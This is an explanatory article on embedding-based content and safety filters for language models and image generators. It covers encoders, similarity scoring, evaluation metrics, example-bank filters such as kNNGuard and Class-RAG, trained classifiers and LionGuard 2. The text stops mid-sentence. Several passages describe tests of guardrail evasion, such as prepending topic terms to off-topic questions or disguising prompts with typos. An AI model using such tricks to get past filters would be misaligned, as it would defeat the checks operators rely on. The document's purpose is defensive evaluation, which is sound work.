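# Embedding-based safeguards: content and safety filters built on learned representations

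## What is an embedding, and how does it represent context?

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model called an encoder computes for a text or an image. Inputs with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. Search engines and recommendation systems use embeddings, as do many of the filters that online services use against harmful content and attacks on AI systems. A filter, or guardrail, allows an input or output, blocks it, or sends it for further checks.

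### What filters guard and how they decide

Social platforms filter users' posts. Companies that offer a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment) filter the prompts people send and the answers the model produces. Developers also filter training data before training a model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) mapped the available tools and put live filtering and offline data cleaning in a single column. Presidio, for example, finds names and credit card numbers, which is useful for both. In practice, filters built for the two tasks catch different material. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four training-data filters, one of them a word blocklist, with three guardrails. The training-data filters missed the categories that the guardrails flagged most, which were intellectual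 property, privacy and political speech.

A rule-based filter matches hand-written keywords, patterns or stored fingerprints (short codes that identify known files) and has no learned weights. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) describes keyword lists as the first of five successive technologies and notes that many platforms still use them for some sensitive terms. The second is classifiers that learn from labelled messages how strongly each individual word predicts toxicity. These classifiers have learned weights but no embeddings, which matters when judging what embeddings add.

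An embedding-based filter makes its decision using a learned representation of the input. Engineers build these filters in three ways, and a result for one design may not hold for the others.

The simplest design freezes the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and trains a small separate classifier on the vectors. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, used this design to detect prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to override the instructions it should follow. They passed 467,057 prompts through three existing encoders, which returned vectors of 1,536, 1,024 and 384 numbers, and trained standard classifiers on these vectors, treating each position as a separate feature.

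In fine-tuning, developers add a classifying layer on top of the encoder and train both the layer and the encoder on labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) made this approach popular with an encoder of the same name. For classification, the only new part is a table of weights with one row per category, and training takes at most a few hours on a single graphics processor.

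A probe reads the activations of the language model that the filter protects, so it needs no separate encoder. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them. According to *GAVEL* (2026), such monitoring is attractive because it can detect a restricted concept inside the model, such as planning a crime, however the text is worded.

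All three differ from prompting a language model, where the operator writes the policy into a prompt, asks whether a message breaks it, and reads the reply. This needs no labelled data, and the operator can change the policy by editing the prompt. The model also computes with vectors internally, but its decision is generated text rather than a score calculated from an embedding.

### From text to a single vector

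A program called a tokenizer first cuts a message, such as "kill the process on port 8080", into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. The encoder then looks up each token's row of numbers in a learned table. At this stage, "kill" has the same numbers in every sentence. The encoder also adds numbers that mark each token's position, because the next step would otherwise ignore word order.

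The next step is attention, the core of the transformer, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each token's vector the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the key of every token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then divides each sum by the square root of the key's length, d, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function). The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

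Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose "kill" gives a weight of 0.5 to "process" and 0.2 to "port" (invented figures). Its new vector then comes mostly from those two words. In "kill the man next door", the same calculation would draw on "man" and "door" instead, so the vector for "kill" would be different. The network runs several of these calculations in parallel in each layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. The last layer still produces one vector per token, but each vector now depends on the whole message.

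A filter usually wants one vector for the whole text, and producing it is called pooling. The common method is to average the token vectors x₁ to xₙ:

e = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

A current Google encoder, described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), averages the token vectors from a transformer that processes text in both directions, then uses a learned matrix to convert the average into 3,072 numbers. The encoders in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead use the vector of an end marker added to the text. They were developed from language models in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so only the last position has information from the entire input. *Causal2Vec* (2025) notes a drawback: this last vector depends heavily on the words near the end, which can skew the embedding of a long text.

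Averaging loses information too. It keeps the centre of the token vectors but discards how they spread around it, so two quite different texts could in principle end up with nearly the same embedding. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have close averages but different spreads. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, plain BERT averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, which starts from BERT and is trained further for comparing texts, averaged 0.018. Such training usually lowered the score, but one of the eight encoders that had it, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, scored higher than the model it started from (0.313 against 0.242).

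### Static and contextual vectors

Embeddings did not always depend on context. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented the method now known as word2vec, which learns one vector for each word in the vocabulary. In one version, a small network learns to predict the words that occur within about ten places of a given word. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also reflect meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

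These vectors are static, so a word has the same vector in every context. "Kill" has one vector whether it refers to a murder, a computer process or a joke. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), acknowledges that the vectors don't capture word order or idiomatic phrases. For example, the meaning of "Air Canada", the airline, can't be derived from "air" and "Canada". Filters built on averages of word vectors had the same limitations. They could recognise an insult that never appeared in their labelled data, because its vector was close to those of known insults, but *The History of Automated Text Moderation* lists negation ("is not an idiot") and harmless words with a toxic meaning ("your brain is a bowl of jello") among their weaknesses.

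BERT's vectors are contextual because of how it was trained. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. In "kill the ___ on port 8080", the missing word could be almost anything until the words "on port 8080" suggest "process". A network can do well at this task only if its vector for each position reflects the rest of the sentence.

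In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector changes with context in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. On average, a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors. Words such as "the" and "of" varied most, even though they have few distinct meanings, so the vectors captured more than dictionary senses. Ethayarajh also found that two random words had almost perfect cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer, an early sign that a high similarity score can mislead.

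### Training an encoder to compare sentences

Averaging good contextual word vectors does not automatically produce good sentence vectors. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared similarity scores from different embeddings with human ratings of sentence pairs across seven datasets. Averaged BERT vectors reached a rank correlation of 54.81, where 100 is perfect agreement, while averaged GloVe vectors, an older static type, reached 61.32. BERT's score rose to 74.89 only after they trained it further to compare sentences, using about a million pairs labelled as agreeing, contradicting or neutral.

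The general name for this is contrastive training. In the version with triplets, which Reimers and Gurevych used on sentences from Wikipedia, each training example has an anchor sentence a, a positive p that should be close to it and a negative n that should be far away. Training reduces the loss

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero once the positive is closer than the negative by a margin of at least 1. Until then, each training step shifts the encoder's weights so that the positive moves in or the negative moves out.

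Newer encoders compare each anchor with many negatives at once. They take the other texts that happen to be in the same training batch and use a loss of this form, where sim is a similarity score and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(a, x)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. Drawing negatives from the batch takes little compute, but *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that in a narrow domain some of them will actually be matches. A collection of messages about one kind of abuse would be such a domain. Developers can also choose harder negatives. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) used sentences that follow from the anchor as positives and sentences that contradict it as negatives, and reached an average correlation of 81.6.

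These formulas contain no term for harm. Developers determine what counts as similar by choosing the pairs, and for general-purpose encoders, similarity is mostly shared topic and meaning.

Computing each embedding separately also saves time. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that BERT takes about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences if it processes each pair together, and about 5 seconds if it embeds each sentence once. A filter that compares messages with stored examples saves time in the same way.

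### Cosine similarity in a small example

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result depends only on the directions of the vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

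The vectors below are invented and have three entries for readability. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, and a single entry is rarely interpretable on its own.

| Message | Invented embedding | Contains "kill" |
|---|---|---|
| kill the process on port 8080 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | yes |
| how do I stop a running program | (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) | no |
| kill the man next door | (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) | yes |

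For the two computing messages, a · b is 0.72 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.74. The vectors' lengths are 0.83 and 0.91, so the cosine is 0.98. The cosine is 0.37 between the port message and the threat, and 0.21 between the program message and the threat. A keyword rule for "kill" would group the port message with the threat, but its vector is closer to that of the question about stopping a program, even though the two messages share no words.

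Safety researchers have used almost the same example for years. *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts that tests whether language models refuse harmless requests, includes questions about how to "kill a Python process" and treats refusals as a sign that a model has focused on single words. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the model Olmo-3-7B-Base answered that question in all eight runs, although adding certain cue words could still make it refuse.

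### Three senses of context

People who say that embeddings "understand context" may mean the surrounding words, the earlier conversation, or the setting and its policy. Attention accounts for the surrounding words, as the example of "kill" shows. A sentence embedding reflects the earlier conversation and the setting only if the encoder's input includes them, because a given encoder computes the same vector for the same text every time.

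The question "How much should I give him?" is ordinary after a message about a dog's worming tablets but alarming after one about drugging a flatmate. If the question is embedded without the earlier message, its vector is the same in both cases. The setting matters in the same way. "I'll kill you next round" is normal in a shooting game's chat but may call for a closer look on a school's messaging service.

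Guardrails also enforce different policies, even when their developers all say they detect "harm". *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* measured agreement between guardrails with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.604 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, whose developers trained them on harm categories from the same academic tradition. It was only 0.340 between Llama-Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.301 between Llama-Guard and Qwen3Guard. Some of that gap probably reflects different definitions of harm rather than mistakes.

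Engineers can supply some of the missing context in the input. BERT accepts two texts packed into one input with a separator between them, so a message can be embedded together with the one before it. Zhang and colleagues join a written instruction to the query before embedding it, and Shanbhogue and colleagues add a short task description, such as "fact checking", during much of the training. But the vector may not change as the instruction requires. On benchmark tasks that test this, where zero means the instruction made no useful difference, Gemini Embedding 2 scored 2.9 and the largest Qwen3 encoder scored 10.06. These tasks test retrieval rather than safety, but the results give reason to doubt that a general encoder can apply a policy simply because it is placed before the message.

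### How to measure a filter

An embedding-based filter normally produces a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. The counts below, again invented, describe a filter's scores on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| Filter's score | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 50 | 5 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.9 | 30 | 40 |
| below 0.5 | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

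With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags 80 harmful and 45 harmless messages, which gives these results:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged items that are truly harmful | 80 / 125 | 64% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that the filter flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that the filter flags | 45 / 900 | 5% |
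| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.71 |

Moving the threshold to 0.9 raises precision to 91% but cuts recall to 50%. Researchers use AUROC to compare filters without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages, which form 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The harmful message falls in a higher band in 70,400 pairs, and both messages fall in the same band in 18,550. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.89.

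Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. If the same filter, at the threshold of 0.5, handles 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 of them, but its 5% false-positive rate now produces 495 false alarms, and precision falls from 64% to 14%. In the data that Ayub and Majumdar collected, 23.5% of the prompts were malicious. The same classifier should have lower precision on a service where attacks are rarer, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

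## How can a filter decide by comparing a text with labelled examples?

The simplest embedding-based filters compare a new message with messages that people have already labelled. The stored messages, their labels and their embeddings form a reference bank. Developers don't have to train a classifier, and an operator can change what the filter blocks by editing the bank. The filter can measure the new message's distance to the average embedding of a class, use the most common label among the closest examples, or pass those examples to a language model to decide.

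### Distance to the average of a class

The centroid of a class is the average of its examples' embeddings. The filter computes the cosine similarity between a new message's embedding and the centroid, then compares the result with a threshold. Each check takes one similarity calculation, however many examples went into the average.

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (2026), tried this on a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. Because every answer costs the operator money, the filter is meant to turn away unrelated questions before they reach the language model. The centroid was the average embedding of 86 export-control questions written by an expert. To set the threshold, they also used 86 unrelated questions from a Japanese safety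 test. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, on all 172 questions.

They then tested both filters on unrelated questions that neither had seen, 34 from the same safety test and 336 from a second collection. To imitate users who disguise their questions, they put between one and five random export-control terms in front of each one. These are the shares of the 336 questions that each filter correctly refused:

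| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Support vector machine, 1 term | Support vector machine, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |

On these 336 questions, the support vector machine refused more questions than the centroid with four of the five encoders, at every number of added terms. The centroid resisted this trick better with only one encoder, although Rzepka and colleagues conclude that it is more resistant than the trained classifier. With multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the added terms evidently moved unrelated questions towards the tight cluster of genuine ones, whereas the researchers suggest that extra terms move a question away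 from it.

The study also did not test how often the filters would turn away a legitimate user. All 86 genuine questions went into training, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Export-control questions differ from the rest in topic, which general-purpose embeddings capture well, but safe and unsafe answers to the same question usually share a topic. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether similarity to the average safe answer could distinguish them, using four frozen encoders and two human-labelled collections. To control for topic, the test compared safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. AUROC was between 0.457 and 0.545, which is close to chance. Scoring the same embeddings along the direction from the average unsafe answer to the average safe one raised AUROC to between 0.588 and 0.738.

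An invented example shows why comparing a text with one average isn't enough. The average safe answer is s = (0.6, 0.1) and the average unsafe answer is u = (0.8, 0.0), where the first number mostly reflects the shared topic. The dot product with s is 0.37 for the safe average and 0.48 for the unsafe one, so unsafe answers typically score as more similar to s than safe answers do. The dot product with the difference s − u = (−0.2, 0.1) is −0.11 for the safe average and −0.16 for the unsafe one. The safe average can't score lower on this second measure, because the gap always equals the squared length of s − u, here 0.05.

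A developer therefore needs examples of both classes. In Kadadekar's tests, between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe answers to other prompts were enough to recover most of the improvement. The resulting filter was still poor. With the threshold set to let through about 5% of unsafe answers, it accepted at most 9.5% of safe answers in the BeaverTails collection and between 15% and 26% in the PKU-SafeRLHF collection.

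### A vote among the nearest examples

Averages also work badly when a class has several unrelated parts. The centroid of a set of requests about drugs and hacking lies somewhere between the two groups and may be close to neither. A nearest-neighbour filter keeps every example separate. It finds the k closest items in the bank and lets them vote, with closer items counting for more:

score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/dᵢ

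Here yᵢ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and dᵢ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a company's IT help desk receives the message "how do I take down the server next door", and its filter finds the five labelled examples most similar to the message. The similarity scores here are invented.

| Stored example | Label (y) | Cosine similarity | Distance (d) | Weight (w) |
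|---|---|---|---|---|
| knock a rival's server offline | harmful (1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| flood a website until it crashes | harmful (1) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 |
| restart a server that has crashed | harmless (0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| shut down a server safely | harmless (0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| kill the process on port 8080 | harmless (0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |

The weights add up to 25, and the harmful examples account for 15, so the score is 15/25 = 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the message. A simple majority vote would have allowed it, since three of the five neighbours are harmless.

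If the company's staff often shut down machines in the next room, the operator can add "take down the server in the next room for maintenance" as a harmless example. Its similarity of 0.95 gives it a weight of 20, and it pushes the port message out of the top five. The score falls to 15/43, or 0.35, and the filter now allows the question. But the edit also lowers the score of any real attack request that lies close to the new example.

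### kNNGuard

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) combines this vote with a second one that uses a language model's activations. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) rebuilds the filter with the original settings and describes it in detail. The filter's bank has 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts, and the 13 examples nearest to the text vote with weight 1/d, where d is the distance to the text.

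One branch compares sentence embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder that turns each text into 384 numbers. The other adds an instruction before the prompt to sort inputs into on-topic and off-topic, then runs the result through an unmodified language model. It reads the activations at the last token in nine layers spread evenly through the model and holds a vote in each layer. Layers that separate the bank's two classes more clearly get more weight. The developers call the method training-free because no model's weights change, but it uses labels in the votes and in weighting the layers.

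Each branch produces a score, and the filter treats the score's distance from 0.5 as the branch's confidence. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, the filter uses only the score from the more confident branch. Scores of 0.90 and 0.60, for example, have confidences of 0.40 and 0.10, so the result is 0.90. Otherwise the filter averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. Scores of 0.70 and 0.35 have confidences of 0.20 and 0.15, so the result is 0.55.

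Ronchetti tested the filter on 300 prompts of up to 256 tokens from Aegis 2.0, a labelled collection covering hate speech, violence, self-harm and similar subjects. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.810 with the language model Qwen3.5-4B and 0.746 with Gemma-4-E4B-it. The activation branch alone reached 0.777 and 0.706, so adding the sentence embeddings improved the score slightly. Replacing MiniLM with a larger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, raised the Gemma result to 0.790. Scores were lower on long texts.

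With only 100 labelled examples, an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 is a useful signal, but many harmless prompts would still score higher than harmful ones.

The developers' results look better, partly because they include easier tasks. Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), an announcement by the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, gives an average F1 of 87.4% over six domains. In three of them the filter only had to recognise a topic, and F1 was 99.1% and 99.3% in the two coding domains and 95.3% in medicine. The average for the other three must therefore have been about 77%. These were general safety, jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training) and prompt injection. As with centroids, comparing a text with examples works better for recognising topics than for recognising harm.

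### Passing the examples to a language model

A filter can add the nearest examples to a language model's input and let the model decide, instead of counting the examples' labels as votes. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early filter of this kind, built at Meta for prompts to image generators. Its library held 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts, each with a short explanation written by a larger model. For every new prompt, the filter retrieved the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones. Counting labels would always have produced a tie, so the language model, Llama-3-8B, had to determine which examples the prompt resembled more. The filter used the probability that the model gave to the answer "unsafe" as its score.

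Chen and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on 61,128 prompts, so it did not rely only on the retrieved examples. On test prompts similar to the training data, the model had an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 1.000, the maximum, both with and without retrieval. When the researchers disguised the prompts with typos, merged words and similar tricks, retrieval raised the average AUPRC from 0.908 to 0.938. Later designs such as *FORTRESS* (2025) leave out the fine-tuning and combine retrieval with an existing language model.

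In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured what retrieved examples add for two newer models, Jev and Laya. Both models read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing a reply. The researchers asked each model whether a post was harmful or offensive, first with the post alone and then with the five most similar labelled posts, which they selected by the cosine similarity of Qwen3 embeddings. These are the AUROC scores:

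| Collection | Jev, post alone | Jev, five precedents | Laya, post alone | Laya, five precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModerationBench (3,689 Bluesky posts) | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.658 | 0.723 |
| OLID (14,046 tweets) | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.702 |
| HateXplain (14,123 posts) | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.604 | 0.515 |

With the labelled examples, Jev improved on all three collections. On ModerationBench it also improved when it chose between "safe" and "unsafe" instead of giving a probability (from 0.893 to 0.936). Laya got worse on two of the three collections, where it flagged many more posts but separated offensive from harmless ones less well. Both models received the same examples, so good retrieval isn't enough if the model uses the examples badly.

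Precedents can also help a filter apply a written policy. Given Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules, Jev identified the exact rule that a sentence broke, or correctly found no violation, in 29.4% of cases. Adding five precedents raised this to 51.6%. On a test with Reddit communities' own rules, accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 53.6%, and always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%.

These experiments had favourable conditions. For the three collections in the table, the precedents came from the same collections as the test posts, so the filter had thousands of relevant decisions to search. A new service would first have to build up such a record.

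### Fixed concept vectors for images

The same comparison works for images. The safety checker released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 uses CLIP, an encoder that places images and text in a shared vector space. According to Boykis (2022), CLIP computes an embedding of each generated image, and the checker blocks the image if its cosine similarity to any of 17 fixed concept vectors is above a threshold. A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also contains three "special care" vectors and a stored weight for each of the 20. The vectors are lists of numbers, so an operator can't review the policy as they could by reading the examples in a reference bank. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* adds little. It gives the purpose as identifying NSFW (sexual or otherwise explicit) images and leaves most other fields blank. Schramowski,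 Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, chose not to use the checker in their research because it flagged too many harmless images, although they considered it suitable for warning users.

### Changing the policy by changing the examples

Developers of example-based filters usually present quick policy changes as the main advantage. Mindgard built a 100-example bank in 7.95 seconds, while fine-tuning the same language model took 6.97 hours. A fairer comparison is probably with its 13,854-prompt bank, which took 6.89 minutes to build. Neither build time includes the time people need to find and label the examples or to check whether the old threshold still works.

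Chen and colleagues tested whether such an update improves decisions. Their filter's AUPRC was only 0.229 on I2P++, a collection of image prompts unlike its training data. It rose to 0.791 after they added 1,691 examples to the library, without retraining the model. Averaged over plain and disguised prompts, AUPRC rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with just 212 new examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691.

However, the new examples came from the validation portions of I2P++ and of a second test collection, so many closely resembled the test prompts. The harmless prompts in I2P++ are all captions of ordinary photographs, while the harmful ones come from a different source. With these examples, the filter may have been detecting captions as much as harm.

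Operators may also need to loosen a policy, which proved much harder with a language model. When Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations, the filter changed its verdict to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. An operator who wants to permit something that the language model learned to reject may therefore have to retrain it. With a nearest-neighbour vote, reversing every label always reverses the result, because a score of s becomes exactly 1 − s.

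The more serious weakness is that a new kind of harm may not resemble any stored example. On I2P++, the filter also showed this weakness before the update, when it scored 0.229, below the 0.361 of a much smaller trained classifier that used no retrieval. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that the security company Sangfor retrains regularly. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, they object that filters with a memory of past attacks must encounter an attack before they can store it, and generalise poorly to variants.

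The voting formula makes this worse, because the score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are overall. If every distance in the help-desk example were 1.8 times as large, the closest neighbour would have a similarity of 0.82 instead of 0.90 and the farthest would have 0.10, but the score would still be 0.60. If the five nearest examples to a new kind of harmful request are all harmless, the score is 0 even when none of them is close.

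A filter can avoid false certainty of this kind by checking the distances themselves. Ming and colleagues compute the average cosine distance from each conversation to its 10 nearest training examples:

novelty = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

The team sets the cutoff so that 99% of the training examples fall below it when each is measured against the rest. Conversations above the cutoff may contain a new harm, a harmless new topic or noise, so the system clusters similar ones and sends a cluster to human reviewers. If the reviewers confirm a new harm, the team retrains the guardrail. The update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work.

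The method has a delay because no one reviews a group until it reaches 30 conversations. Most new harm categories are discovered through customers' reports. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection too unreliable for new jailbreak techniques, so they have security staff collect examples from customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and online forums.

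## How is a classifier trained on embeddings, and how well does it work?

A trained classifier uses a formula instead of the reference bank. Developers fit the formula to labelled embeddings, and the filter then needs only the resulting weights.

### Logistic regression on a frozen embedding

The simplest classifier head is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding x by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

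p = sigmoid(w · x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training looks for weights that make this loss small across the labelled examples, where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In the basic procedure, each example shifts the weights in proportion to the error, p − y. The learning rate η sets the size of the shift:

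w ← w − η(p − y)x and b ← b − η(p − y)

This example uses the invented three-number embeddings from the first section. With all weights and b at zero and η = 1, every message starts with a 0.5 probability of being harmful. The first training example is "kill the man next door", (0.1, 0.9, 0.3), labelled harmful. The error is −0.5, so training adds 0.5 times the embedding to the weights and 0.5 to b, which gives w = (0.05, 0.45, 0.15) and b = 0.5. The second example is "kill the process on port 8080", (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), labelled harmless. The classifier now gives it a 0.66 probability of being harmful, so training subtracts 0.66 times its embedding from the weights and 0.66 from b, which gives w = (−0.47, 0.32, 0.08) and b = −0.16.

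After these two steps, the threat has a probability of 0.53 and the port message 0.39. "How do I stop a running program" was not used in training, but it has a probability of 0.37 because its embedding is close to that of the port message. Real training repeats such steps over thousands of examples.

Training changes only w and b, which together contain 385 numbers if the encoder returns 384. The head can therefore use only the distinctions that the encoder makes. If a harmful and a harmless text have the same embedding, no choice of weights will separate them. Decision trees and small neural networks can draw more complicated boundaries than logistic regression, but they have the same limit.

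How well a classifier works depends on the encoder. Broyde and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, tested frozen encoders on 1,800 pairs of medical requests written by a language model. Each pair contained a harmful and a legitimate request about the same condition and of almost the same length, so neither topic nor length could be used to tell them apart. With a logistic regression head and a false-positive rate of 5%, recall was 55.7% for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 78.7% for the larger BGE-Large and 92.6% for Google's text-embedding-004.

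A harder version banned telltale words such as "without", "fake" and "safely" from both halves of each pair. Recall fell to 33.7% for MiniLM and 52.5% for BGE-Large, so much of what the heads had learned from these two encoders was evidently word choice. Frozen encoders did much better at finding personal details such as names and record numbers, and the two local encoders were right more than 98% of the time on that task.

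### Fine-tuning the encoder

Fine-tuning removes the limit by training the encoder as well. The slope of the same loss with respect to the embedding is (p − y)w. If a harmful text gets too low a probability, training changes the encoder's weights to move the text's embedding in the direction of w, and if a harmless text gets too high a probability, its embedding moves the opposite way. Over many examples, the embeddings of harmful and harmless texts move apart, even if the texts share a topic.

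On the original medical pairs, fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.889 to 0.950 for MiniLM and from 0.953 to 0.979 for BGE-Large. But text-embedding-004 reached 0.983 without fine-tuning, so choosing a better encoder can help as much as fine-tuning a weaker one.

Broyde and Joshi also built a test with four rules for a clinic's assistant, covering personal data, medical advice, simple language and the clinic's reputation. The fine-tuned BGE-Large classified 98.9% of 1,000 texts correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a language model given the policy as a prompt and no training examples, reached 99.2%. BGE-Large took 39 milliseconds per text and Gemini took 569. The test conditions favour a trained classifier. One model wrote all the texts from 50 scenarios, so the training and test texts must have been very similar.

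Developers can also fine-tune an embedding model with the triplet loss described in the first section. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on prompts from Aegis, Nvidia's safety dataset. In each triplet, the anchor and the positive had the same label and the negative had a different one. They gave each kind of harm its own label so that training would not force threats and drug questions into a single cluster. They then trained a small neural network on the new embeddings. The finished filter has 67 million parameters (trainable numbers).

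It classified 88.8% of 1,037 test prompts correctly and had an F1 of 0.89. That equals the scores of WildGuard, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and of an Nvidia model with 43 billion. However, Zheng and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from earlier publications and removed prompts labelled "Needs Caution" from their own test set. Aegis's developers had counted those prompts as unsafe, so the larger models were probably tested on harder prompts.

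Meta's Llama Guard, another language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, had an F1 of only 0.62 in this comparison. Its AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.930, against 0.946 for the small filter. Llama Guard therefore ranked prompts almost as well as the small filter, so most of the difference in F1 must come from the thresholds the two systems use to label prompts unsafe.

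The amount of training data made more difference than the details of the method. Average F1 rose from 0.816 with a fifth of the data to 0.872 with all of it, and had not levelled off. Four variants of the loss function gave accuracies between 87.5% and 88.2%.

### LionGuard 2

The best-documented filter with a frozen encoder is LionGuard 2, which the Singapore government uses to check the text entering and leaving its AI applications. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often in one sentence, in a form of speech known as Singlish.

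The training set has 26,207 texts: 20,333 comments from local online forums, 2,098 comments that a language model rewrote as chatbot requests, and 3,776 texts from public English collections. Language models also supplied the labels. To choose the models, the team had six people and six models label examples, then kept the three models that agreed best with the people. The team discarded texts on which those three disagreed. About 13% of the final texts are unsafe.

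OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and its weights stay fixed during training. Only a small neural network with 0.85 million parameters (3.2 megabytes) is trained. Its two shared layers feed six category heads, for hateful, sexual, violent and insulting content, self-harm and other misconduct, and a separate head that only classifies text as safe or unsafe.

Four of the categories have two levels of severity. In the hateful category, for example, level 1 is a discriminatory remark and level 2 is hate speech. Text at level 2 is always also at level 1, so the head gives two probabilities with a fixed order:

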